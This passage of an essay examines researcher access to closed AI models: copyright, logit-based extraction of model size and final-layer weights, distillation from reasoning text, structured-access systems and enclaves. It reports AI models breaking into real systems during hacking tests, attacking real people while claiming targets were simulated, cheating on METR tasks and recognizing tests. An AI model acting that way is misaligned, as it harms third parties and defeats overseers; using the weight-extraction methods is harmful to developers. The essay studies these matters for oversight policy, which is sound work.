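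The legal status of weights could therefore decide whether a European researcher may unlock them. The milder rules apply if weights are part of a program, and the stricter ones apply if they are some other protected work. An app that combines code and weights might be both. In *Nintendo v. PC Box* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that the stricter directive protects video games because they contain graphics and sound as well as code. But it required the protection to be proportionate, and told national courts to look at how people actually use the equipment that gets around the lock. A researcher could cite that part of the ruling to argue that a tool for reading activations has a lawful purpose.

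European researchers also have a right to copy works for text and data mining (analyzing them by computer) if they work for a research organization and have lawful access. A contract can't remove this right, but the right doesn't cover computer programs or let researchers bypass technical protections themselves. They have to ask the rightholder, or ultimately the government, for a way to make the copies.

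In October 2026 Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind a widely used set of open copyright licenses, asked the European Commission for a broader, mandatory research exception across the EU (*Key Issues*, 2026). Neither a contract nor a technical lock could override the exception, and it would also cover partnerships with companies. If the EU adopted it, and if it covered software, a researcher could open the locked model stored on a laptop, but not one on a company's server.

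## What could leak through deeper access?

Companies keep the models on their servers closed mainly by choice, and they have serious reasons. Training a leading model takes enormous spending on data, chips and staff, but the result is a file that anyone can copy. If the file leaks, the company can't get it back, and whoever has it can remove the safeguards with a little fine-tuning. The company also can't be sure who is asking for access, since an account in a university's name may belong to a rival. Someone who collects enough harmless-looking numbers may also learn more from them than anyone expected.

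OpenAI gave two reasons for not disclosing GPT-4's size or design when it released the model in 2023. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) quotes them as "the competitive landscape" and the "safety implications of large-scale models". These reasons involve three separate harms. A thief might take the whole model, a rival might learn how the company designed it, or someone might use what they learned to hurt people. Access that makes one of these more likely may have little effect on the others.

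### How scores revealed the size of a model

Carlini and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, also produced the best evidence that small disclosures add up. They worked out part of the design of several OpenAI models from public API responses alone.

A language model's last step multiplies its final activations, called the hidden state, by a fixed matrix of weights to get the logits. Imagine a toy model with three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", and a hidden state of just two numbers, a and b. Its matrix produces these scores:

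z_yes = a, z_no = b, z_maybe = a + b

A prompt with the hidden state (2, 1) gets the scores (2, 1, 3), and a prompt with (1, 3) gets (1, 3, 4). A third prompt, with (3, −1), gets (3, −1, 2), which is twice the first list minus the second. Every other prompt also gives a combination of the first two lists. On a three-dimensional graph, all the points would lie on one plane, so an outsider who saw only the scores could tell that the hidden state has two numbers.

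The same argument works at full size. If a model has v tokens and a hidden state of d numbers, its final matrix W has v rows and d columns. Put the hidden states for n prompts side by side in a matrix H, and the logits are

Z = WH, so rank(Z) ≤ d

where the rank is the number of lists that aren't mixtures of the others. Hidden states nearly always vary in all d directions, so the rank rises with each new prompt until it reaches d and then stops. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, Carlini and colleagues got the right answer to within one. On GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because that model really uses only 757 directions.

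They then tried the method on five OpenAI models with the company's permission, so the experiment didn't test the legal limits on reverse engineering. OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct.

| OpenAI model | Numbers in the hidden state | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
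| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI asked them not to publish the two GPT-3.5 sizes. But Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) had independently found the same weakness, and their paper, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated a size of about 4,096 for a version of gpt-3.5-turbo. They measured closer to 4,600 but guessed that faulty data had inflated the result, so they chose the nearest lower power of two because developers usually use powers of two.

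Logits can also reveal the final matrix, but not completely. If the toy model doubled every number in its hidden states and halved every weight in the matrix, its scores would stay the same, so an outsider couldn't tell the two versions apart. The argument also doesn't extend to earlier layers, whose calculations aren't simple multiplications by a matrix. In Llama 3.1 8B, the final matrix has about 128,000 × 4,096 entries, or 6 to 7% of the model's weights, and the share is smaller in larger models. In a blog post also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers answer "Probably not" to the question of whether their attack could extend to a whole model.

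### What the providers changed

The researchers warned the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API about 90 days later, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both restricted the combined use of two features, one that returned the probabilities of likely tokens and one that let customers raise or lower a token's score. According to the blog post, this made the attack much more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never let customers adjust scores, so its models were not vulnerable.

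The change also removed data unrelated to theft. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user described using the two features together to track the probabilities of chosen tokens. After March 3, the API reported probabilities only for the most likely tokens. Researchers need the missing probabilities to study whether a model has a hidden tendency toward an answer it rarely gives. Academics were still complaining about lost logits later that year, when they asked the Copyright Office for an exemption.

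Finlayson and colleagues had hoped providers would keep the feature, because it lets customers check for changes to a model. Every model has its own plane of possible logits. If the logits change but stay on the same plane, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the plane changes, the provider has retrained the final layer or replaced the model. A researcher could use this to check whether a model changed during an experiment.

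OpenAI and Google gave up these benefits to stop a leak that Carlini and colleagues themselves judged to have no immediate practical consequences. The precaution was defensible, since nobody knew what a follow-up attack might achieve, but the companies lost little by taking it because much of the loss fell on researchers.

Logits can reveal something about the prompt as well. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the top 20 logits were enough to predict, better than chance, details of an input that the model hadn't been asked about. This matters little if researchers write their own prompts, but it would matter more if a company released logits or activations computed from customers' conversations or confidential instructions.

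### Why rich outputs make imitation easier

A rival doesn't need the weights to benefit from a model. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Suppose the teacher gives the next word a 60% chance of being "truth", 30% of being "lie" and 10% of being "world". A student that sees one reply learns only that the teacher wrote "truth". A student that sees the logits gets all three probabilities at once. In training, it tries to minimize

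−Σ_i p_i log q_i

where p_i is the teacher's probability for token i and q_i is its own. With text alone, the sum shrinks to −log q for the single word the teacher happened to choose.

Reasoning text, the working that many models write before they answer, also helps the student by showing it the intermediate steps. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) measured the benefit with DeepSeek's R1, whose reasoning is public. The student was a Qwen model with seven billion weights, trained on about 10,000 problems. MATH500 is a set of competition mathematics problems, and JEEBench covers physics, chemistry and mathematics.

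| What the student learned from | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| R1's answers | 61.0% | 21.6% |
| R1's answers and summaries of its reasoning | 63.0% | 24.0% |
| R1's answers and an imitation of its reasoning | 71.8% | 36.3% |
| R1's answers and its full reasoning | 72.2% | 43.7% |

Training a student model on R1's answers alone made it worse, while training it on R1's full reasoning raised its JEEBench score by 15 points. Hiding the reasoning therefore protects something valuable. But Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model to write plausible reasoning from R1's answers and summaries, and training the student on that reasoning recovered about half of the gain.

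Zhang and colleagues also tried this on GPT-5.4 mini, whose reasoning is hidden. Collecting 10,000 responses cost $173, and the student scored 43.7% on JEEBench. But a student trained on R1's public reasoning got the same score, so on that test the rival gained no advantage over using an open model. The researchers expect imitation to help more when the model with hidden reasoning is far stronger than the open ones.

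### How reasoning text disappeared from view

OpenAI hid its models' reasoning from the start. When it released o1-preview in September 2024, ChatGPT users saw a summary, and API customers paid for reasoning tokens they couldn't see. *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) quotes the company's reasons, which included user experience, "competitive advantage" and monitoring the reasoning for signs of manipulation.

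The last reason is that unfiltered reasoning may contain offensive or dangerous material, so a company that published it would want to train the model to clean up its reasoning. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a blog post from June 2025, explains the worry that a model trained this way might learn to leave bad thoughts out of its reasoning, where monitors would otherwise have found them. Willison called the decision "a big step backwards" for developers who need to know how a model handled their prompts.

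DeepSeek did the opposite with R1 in January 2025 and showed the full text of the model's reasoning. Other leading companies followed OpenAI, and by 2026 commercial APIs typically returned an answer with a short summary of the reasoning. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, still recovered hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, though their attack stopped working after they reported it.

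OpenAI's argument about monitoring is a good reason not to show raw reasoning to every user, but it is a weak reason to refuse a few researchers who agree to keep the text private, because their access wouldn't create the same pressure to clean up the reasoning. The competitive argument still applies to them, since someone could use a single leaked archive to train a student model.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

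In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and Moonshot allegedly also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

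Anthropic based these claims on network addresses, payment patterns, details of the requests and information from other companies. Outsiders can't examine most of that evidence. Anthropic also had a policy interest in the result, because it argued in the same post for American export controls on chips. It acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use on their own models. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins.

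If Anthropic's account is right, rivals extracted a great deal through the ordinary text access it sells to the public, and refusing activations to interpretability researchers would not have stopped any of it. But the case supports the companies' worry about verifying who applicants are. Anthropic reports that the fraudsters most often exploited its programs for education, security research and startups, so a university email address would be poor proof that an applicant is an independent researcher.

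### Could a researcher reconstruct the whole model?

Theft of the weights is the most serious harm, because the thief gets the entire model and can run it without the developer's knowledge. RAND, an American research organization, called weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work in a 2024 report on protecting them. The security company Irregular, whose chief executive helped write the report, published a summary titled *Securing AI Model Weights*. It lists 38 methods of attack and describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, with five levels of security to match. *Picking AI's Brain*, a note on the report by the law firm Hogan Lovells, includes running unauthorized code and compromising existing credentials among nine categories of attack.

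Most of this danger exists whether or not researchers have access. A service that returns activations would add some, because each researcher's login is another credential to steal. The amount depends on what the login gives access to. If it lets the user request activations but not reach the weights file, a thief could do no more with it than the researcher could.

Activations could also reveal weights, but the risk depends heavily on how many activations a researcher collects. Suppose a researcher fits a probe using 8,192 activations from each of 1,000 replies, or about 8 million numbers. The largest Llama 3.1 model has nearly 50,000 times as many weights, so an experiment of that size can't leak a copy of the model.

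Unlimited activations would be another matter. In the toy model, scores alone couldn't determine the matrix, but scores and hidden states together can. If w₁ and w₂ are the unknown weights for "yes", the first two prompts give

2w₁ + w₂ = 2 and w₁ + 3w₂ = 1

and the only solution is w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0, which are the true weights. In principle, someone who received every number entering and leaving every matrix, for many thousands of tokens, could solve for most of a real model in the same way. A company would therefore be right to refuse unlimited downloads. It could still return activations from a few layers, in limited amounts, or run the analysis itself and return only the results.

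Access to gradients may need tighter limits. Carlini and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers could use gradients to copy a two-layer network almost exactly. Such methods have worked only on small, simple networks, and Carlini and colleagues give several reasons they don't scale to language models. The evidence so far supports caution about providing gradients in bulk, but it doesn't justify refusing to compute any.

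### What would rivals learn about the design?

Activations would almost certainly reveal some design details. Anyone who receives the full list of activations from one layer can count them to learn the model's width, which Carlini and colleagues spent up to $800 to discover from outside. Lists from every layer would also reveal the number of layers.

These facts seem to be worth little to a competitor. Finlayson and colleagues argue that knowing the width wouldn't help a rival recover the final matrix or improve its own model. OpenAI evidently cared about keeping its GPT-3.5 sizes private, but that doesn't show how much a rival would have gained from them. Outsiders can also work out a model's number format from probabilities alone. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues did this with only 20 values and found that OpenAI had moved from 32-bit numbers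 in GPT-4 to a 16-bit format in GPT-4o.

Activations could be more useful to a rival as training material than text alone, since a student model could learn to match the teacher's intermediate values as well as its words. The R1 experiments suggest that richer material can help a great deal, but they tested reasoning text, so they don't show how much activations would help. The probe experiment used a thousand replies, a tenth of the number of problems in the R1 experiments. A sensible limit on quantity would protect against imitation as well as theft.

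Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work with several developers might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. That risk comes mostly from conversations and internal documents, which a researcher who only receives activations over the internet wouldn't have access to.

### Would deeper access help people cause harm?

Sella Nevo, one of the RAND report's authors, told VentureBeat it was plausible that models would have major importance for national security within two years. Nevo's examples included help with biological weapons. Two years later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, which supports the concern about dangerous abilities.

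Deeper access isn't always more dangerous. As an example of deliberate misuse, Charnock and colleagues describe an evaluator who uses a version of a model that doesn't refuse requests to help carry out a cyberattack. That person needs only to send prompts and read replies. A researcher who receives activations from the ordinary, protected model gets no dangerous instructions that the public couldn't also get.

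Gradients could still help an attacker indirectly by guiding a search for prompts that defeat safeguards. But in the unlearning experiment described earlier, even prompt searches that used gradients recovered almost nothing from the best-protected model, though this result may not hold for larger models.

Fine-tuning carries more risk, because it brought back much of the missing knowledge in the same experiment. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who can fine-tune a model and inspect its filters may learn ways around those filters, which would help criminals if leaked. Access to activations carries less risk. A researcher might learn where a model represents dangerous knowledge, but would need to change the model, or find a prompt with the same effect, to use it.

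Charnock and colleagues think evaluators are unlikely to leak information, and that companies can reduce the risk with confidentiality agreements, limited permissions and records of what each person did. This is their judgment rather than a measured rate of leaks. It seems reasonable for a small group whose identities the company has checked, but much less reasonable for a program that accepts anyone with an institutional address.

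### Are companies also avoiding embarrassment?

Critics suspect that companies refuse access partly to keep outsiders from finding something embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues, who aren't hostile to the companies, include reputational damage from "concerning model behaviours" among the risks of deeper access. A company that accepted their list would have a reason to refuse researchers even if its weights were completely secure. Anthropic's consumer terms also mention reputational harm, and Midjourney banned Reid Southen after he published unflattering results.

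Several companies have offered paying customers fine-tuning, which can weaken safeguards, but no commercial API returns activations. If misuse were their only concern, it would make more sense to offer activations and withhold fine-tuning. Activations would be more useful to rivals, which may explain the choice, but companies might also see more demand for fine-tuning, and supplying activations would take new engineering.

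Some evidence counts against this suspicion. Anthropic published the finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 often recognizes tests, which weakens confidence in the company's own safety results. OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to attack its models, confirmed that they had succeeded, and let them publish the method but asked them to withhold two numbers. The companies could still have wanted to avoid embarrassment in other cases, since both controlled what outsiders could examine. A better test would be whether a company that is satisfied with a researcher's security still insists on approving the findings.

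## How does structured access work?

Structured access lets outsiders run approved operations on a closed model while the company keeps the weights on its own servers. Toby Shevlane set out the idea in 2022 as a safer way to deploy AI. Developers would offer powerful models through cloud services instead of releasing them, which would let developers block dangerous uses and make it harder for users to modify or reverse engineer the models. An ordinary commercial API fits that description, so the idea at first offered researchers nothing new.

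In a 2023 report for the Oxford Martin School, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager matched kinds of research with the functions each would need from such an interface. Charnock and colleagues draw on it for two examples. Someone checking a company's published test score needs to control how the software picks tokens, because the score can change with that setting. Someone looking for a hidden behavior may want to fine-tune the model with a custom loss function, which is the formula whose value training tries to minimize. Companies that sell fine-tuning usually choose the formula and let customers supply only the training examples.

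### One experiment, from laptop to server

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built NDIF to meet the need that Bucknall and Trager described. The Fiotto-Kaufman team's "truth" and "lie" experiment on Llama 3.1 8B takes three lines of code in NNsight, the software that runs on the researcher's laptop.

The code selects a step in the model's 17th layer, sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 to 10 at the last token, and marks the model's output for saving. NNsight records these instructions as an "intervention graph", a diagram of values and the operations that connect them, before carrying them out. A link called a getter copies a value from the model into the experiment, and a setter puts a value into the model. Setting the activations to 10 needs only a setter, since 10 doesn't depend on anything in the model. To double the three activations instead, the researcher would fetch them with a getter, multiply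 them by two and return them with a setter.

The graph can't contain loops. A researcher can read layer 10 and use the result to change layer 17, but can't read layer 20 and use it to change layer 17 in the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 17.

NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a text file. The server already has the model in memory and runs it as far as the named step, which multiplies a list of activations h by a matrix of weights W. With the three neurons set to 10, the result changes from Wh to

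Wh + Σ_j (10 − h_j) w_j

where j runs over the three neurons and w_j is the column of W that belongs to neuron j. The remaining 15 layers process the altered result as usual.

The server then returns the saved output, which includes about 128,000 logits for every token in the prompt. The laptop finds the highest logit at the last position and prints "lie". The researcher could instead have run that step on the server and received a single token.

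Doing more of the work on the server saves time in larger experiments. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, a system that spreads a model over many people's computers. NDIF was much faster at experiments that edit activations, which Petals has to send to the researcher and then receive back. With a closed model, returning less data would also reduce what could leak.

### What a closed developer would have to add

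NDIF serves only open-weight models. Its builders think companies could adopt the same design for closed models and encourage them to do so. But NDIF's protections mainly let many people share a model safely. Users work with a copy of the weights, so one person's changes can't spoil another's experiment. A closed developer would also have to stop users from reading that copy.

Blocking direct requests for the weights would not be enough. Suppose a researcher runs the experiment twice, setting neuron 394 first to 10 and then to 11, and saves the result of the altered step each time. Nothing else has changed, so apart from rounding, the difference between the two results is w_394, a column of 4,096 weights. Repeating this for all 14,336 neurons at that step would reveal a matrix of nearly 59 million weights.

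A service that lets researchers both edit and read activations therefore needs tighter limits than one that only lets them read. The first kind of service could withhold activations from the layers just after an edit, cap the number of edited runs, or return only the words the model produces. The "truth" and "lie" experiment would still work under any of these rules.

NNsight also needs an outline of the model that lists its parts and their sizes, which NDIF's users download from Hugging Face. A closed developer would have to disclose those details or supply a simplified outline. It would also have to check who its users are and keep records of their experiments. It might need different software, because the fast systems that many companies use to serve language models don't allow inspection.

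Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe a similar system, Garçon, which Anthropic built for its own staff in 2021. It lets researchers inspect and alter large models on a remote cluster. Garçon users can run any code they like, so they can't safely share a copy of the model, and giving each user a separate one is expensive. NDIF accepts only graphs of known operations, so many people can share one copy. A company that already gives its employees this kind of access would mostly need to make it safe and affordable for outside researchers.

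### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators. Each level adds to the one before it.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Text, including the model's reasoning; versions without refusals and from earlier in training; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; control over how the software picks tokens; token probabilities; the filters' responses | All activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; direct access to the filters |
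| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, brief statements about the company's own tests, details of safeguards | Settings and tools used with the model; how the company ran its tests | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

They believe Level 2 is "clearly within reach" for leading companies, because it is unlikely to create serious security risks and companies have offered much of it before. Token probabilities alone would let evaluators run some tests with far fewer queries. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 tries, an evaluator who collects 100 replies has about a 90% chance of missing it. An evaluator with token probabilities could read the answer's probability from a single run, provided the API reports unlikely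 tokens.

Level 2 offers interpretability researchers much less. It would let them repeat the fine-tuning test that exposed Cedar in the sandbagging contest, but they couldn't fit a probe, because only Level 3 gives access to activations. Charnock and colleagues call Level 3 more experimental and suggest it for models much more capable than their predecessors, or for when privacy tools can reliably support it.

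Even Level 1 requires 20 days, which is more time than companies have usually given. That figure comes from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. During a longer test, though, the company may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one the evaluators studied.

### What outside evaluators have received

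Brundage and colleagues found that, up to December 2025, the few evaluators who got more than ordinary customer access usually got it under confidential, one-off contracts. In 2026, the best-connected evaluators received more text and information.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a month-long assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, and explained how it used and monitored AI agents. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small operations without human permission, but couldn't make them very hard to stop.

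For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, along with raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR tried to measure how long software tasks had to be, in human working time, for the model to fail half of them. The result was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, so METR treated neither figure as reliable.

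METR found the obvious cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. METR worried more about a future model that cheated less, since such a model might only have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, outsiders can't rule this out with ordinary pre-release tests and would need "deep access to internal systems". METR doesn't list activations or weights among the things it received for either project.

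In July 2026, during a hacking test run by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the test in simulation, read the model's reasoning and asked it questions. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

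Activations might help show whether the model represented its targets as real while it was attacking them. Järviniemi and colleagues describe their evidence as the model's behavior and reasoning. Anthropic could go further in its own investigation of that summer's incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions using interpretability methods to inspect the models' internal state. If the two investigations disagreed about what the model had recognized, outsiders could not settle the question.

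Time also limits what evaluators can learn from text. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review such investigations and to be allowed to run the models and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

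Goodfire's partnership with OpenAI, which explicitly covers model internals, is the clearest exception to this pattern so far.

### Programs for researchers

Company programs for academics mostly make ordinary access cheaper. OpenAI has given researchers API credits, and Anthropic has offered 10,000 scientists free use of Claude to start with. Anthropic also runs a fellowship in which its staff mentor outsiders on safety projects. When it announced the fellowship in December 2024, it expected fellows to use open models and public APIs. These programs can fund a great deal of useful work, but they don't give researchers access to a closed model's activations.

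Other programs give selected organizations models with stronger hacking abilities. *Policy Pulse* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was vetting applicants through a program called Daybreak Blue, and Google through one called Fairwind. Google said it was working with more than 650 partners. Neither company had published its criteria for admission, so an independent researcher couldn't tell whether it was worth applying. But Google's figure suggests that a company can vet outsiders in large numbers.

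### Anthropic's pause in cyber testing

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during hacking tests with Irregular, an outside partner. A misunderstanding had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The British institute reported its own incident five days later. Anthropic then paused all external cyber evaluations of its pre-release models and briefly paused its internal ones.

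By August 31 it had resumed the external tests under new conditions. Partners must run hacking tests in a sealed environment, which by default has no internet access. Before the test begins, they must have the model try to escape from that environment. They must check that each task is solvable, because agents that face an impossible task often look for another way to complete it. They must also monitor each run and stop it if the model exceeds its instructions.

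The pause was a reasonable response to real break-ins, and it lasted only weeks. But *Policy Pulse* complained that Anthropic had narrowed outside testing just as models were becoming much better at hacking. The episode also shows how completely evaluators depend on Anthropic, which could stop every external test of this kind at once.

Anthropic's reasons for the pause wouldn't justify stopping most interpretability research. A hacking test gives a model tools and a target, and a model that escapes can use those tools on someone else. A researcher who records activations for a fixed list of prompts doesn't give the model tools or a target.

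### The company's control over research

Under structured access, the company decides who gets access and which operations the interface supports. The supported operations can determine which questions researchers can study. For example, if the server returned activations but didn't allow edits to them, a researcher could find a sign of test awareness but couldn't suppress it to see whether the model's behavior changed.

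Companies may also control publication. OpenAI required METR to submit its report on GPT-5.6 Sol for approval. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and says it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block risk conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

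The four-company assessment had better terms. The companies couldn't veto the public report, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication only to notify them. They could still remove non-public information about themselves, and any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out until it approved the use of its information.

METR is unusually frank about how its dependence on good relations with companies affected its work. A reader commented under the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR challenged relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. Each of these decisions may have been sensible, but readers can't see what METR left out.

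Evaluators depend on developers more for access than for money. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and free tokens. It has also evaluated models without their developers' involvement, including DeepSeek's V3 and R1. DeepSeek had already released both models, so it could not refuse METR access.

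A closed developer can refuse access at any time. In September 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK's safety testing institute but gave American organizations access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says it was the first Anthropic model that the institute didn't get to test before release. Anthropic gave no public explanation at the time. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra a week earlier.

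Later that month, the White House reportedly asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The request covered Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). An unnamed American official described this as standard policy for every new leading model. A government's request can therefore also end access that depends on a company's goodwill, even when the evaluator is an ally's official institute.

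### Proposals for independent auditors

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to be able to reach an unwelcome conclusion without losing their access or income. They cite Enron's collapse as a warning against relying on auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

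Brundage and colleagues propose that AI auditors disclose their financial ties to companies and work under standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. People who move between an AI company and an auditor would have to wait before working on audits that involve their former employer. Brundage and colleagues also want researchers to explore ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit.

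Under their plan, auditors would choose their own measures instead of checking only the ones a company prefers. Companies could correct factual errors but not unduly influence the conclusions. If a public report had to omit sensitive details, the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would still see the full version. A nonprofit body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises financial auditors in the United States.

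Standard terms could have helped METR by ruling out undisclosed withdrawals and a company's right to approve conclusions. New ways of paying auditors would have made less difference, because the companies weren't paying METR for these assessments. Even an auditor the company doesn't pay risks losing access if the company can refuse it without consequences. Brundage and colleagues hope to make refusal costly by having governments require audits when they buy AI systems and by encouraging insurers to take audits into account.

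Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could all gain from more demand for audits. That doesn't make the proposals wrong, but it may help explain why they suit professional auditors better than academics. An auditor checks a company's claims or compares its practices with a standard. An interpretability researcher may want to know how a model plans a sentence, which the company may never have made a claim about. The proposals include access to model internals, but only as much as an audit requires. A small university lab might also struggle to get accredited.

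### Cost, staff time and security

The computation required is probably the weakest objection to giving outsiders access to a model's activations. Collecting activations from 1,000 replies for a probe takes roughly as much computation as producing those replies for a customer, plus copying and storing the activations. Circuit tracing can take far more, but a company could charge for it or set a quota.

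A stronger objection is that structured access takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies need experienced people to build safeguards and supervise evaluators, and that those people may be busy. They suggest standard procedures, which would leave less to negotiate, and a single employee to coordinate each evaluation. In spring 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Its specialists were evidently busy already, but the company was also able to find people for work it considered urgent.

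Anthropic used part of that effort to reduce the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. A research service could undo some of that progress if it created new accounts close to the weights. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, which would limit the risk. In describing the July incidents, Anthropic also admitted that its security work had overlooked evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all", which gives companies another reason for caution.

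METR considers it very reasonable for a company to check a report for technical secrets before publication. A review that covers only such secrets, has a deadline and can't change the conclusions could meet most of a company's security needs. A general right to approve the findings goes further than security requires.

Researchers have to trust the company as well. On a system like NDIF, a researcher sends the whole experiment to the server, so a company that ran one for its closed model could see what the test measures and train its next model to pass. The researcher also can't be sure the server ran the same model the public uses. Sending the same prompts to the public product and comparing the replies would catch a crude substitution, but not a subtle one. One proposed solution is hardware that isolates the model and the experiment from both parties.

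## Can secure enclaves protect both the model and the research?

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. A company can load a secret model into it, a researcher can load a secret experiment, and neither can copy what the other brought. Google has tried this with one of its closed models, but the evaluators worked only with prompts and replies. Another trial involved reading activations, but from a model that anyone can download.

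### How an enclave works

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 secret prompts and a program that fits a probe to the activations they produce in a closed model. The researcher and the company that owns the model rent a machine from a cloud provider.

The manufacturer puts secret numbers in the machine's processor and publishes certificates that let anyone check the chip's signature. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key disappears when the enclave stops. A cloud provider employee who opened the machine and read the memory would get only scrambled data.

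Encryption wouldn't help if the software inside the enclave sent the weights to the researcher. So as each layer of software loads, the machine computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the list of hashes, a step called attestation. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the source code should also be public and produce an identical file every time someone builds it. Otherwise a matching hash would show that the enclave was running some fixed program, but not which one.

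The company and the researcher each compare the signed hashes with those of the software they have agreed to. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes including a public key with the signed list, while the matching private key never leaves the enclave. If the hashes match, the company encrypts its weights and the researcher encrypts the experiment so that only the enclave can decrypt them. A machine running different software would fail the check and receive neither.

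The enclave then decrypts both sets of files, runs the model and fits the probe. It releases the result the two sides agreed on, such as the probe's accuracy, and shuts down.

Attestation can also show which model the server ran. Schnabl and colleagues include a hash of the weights in the signed result. Customers can then check that they are using the model the researcher tested if the company also serves them from an enclave; otherwise, they have to trust the company's claim.

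### Guarded rooms

Companies can also protect secrets by vetting and supervising the people who see them. A researcher might work in the company's office on a computer with no internet connection, and staff might check any notes before the researcher takes them out of the building. Charnock and colleagues list escorts, background checks and document review rooms among the safeguards that other industries routinely use. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material only to part of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

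On-site work suits exploratory research better than an enclave does, because researchers can look at a result and immediately try something else. But the company has to trust them not to pass on what they remember, and they have to trust that the company's computer isn't recording the experiment. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) called on-site work "the preferred but currently unfeasible format". Companies have since let a few evaluators into their offices, so it is evidently feasible on a small scale. A British government case study, *OpenMined*, adds that on-site work restricts who can take part and when, and that auditors have to follow the company's rules and rely on its resources.

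### From recommender systems to language models

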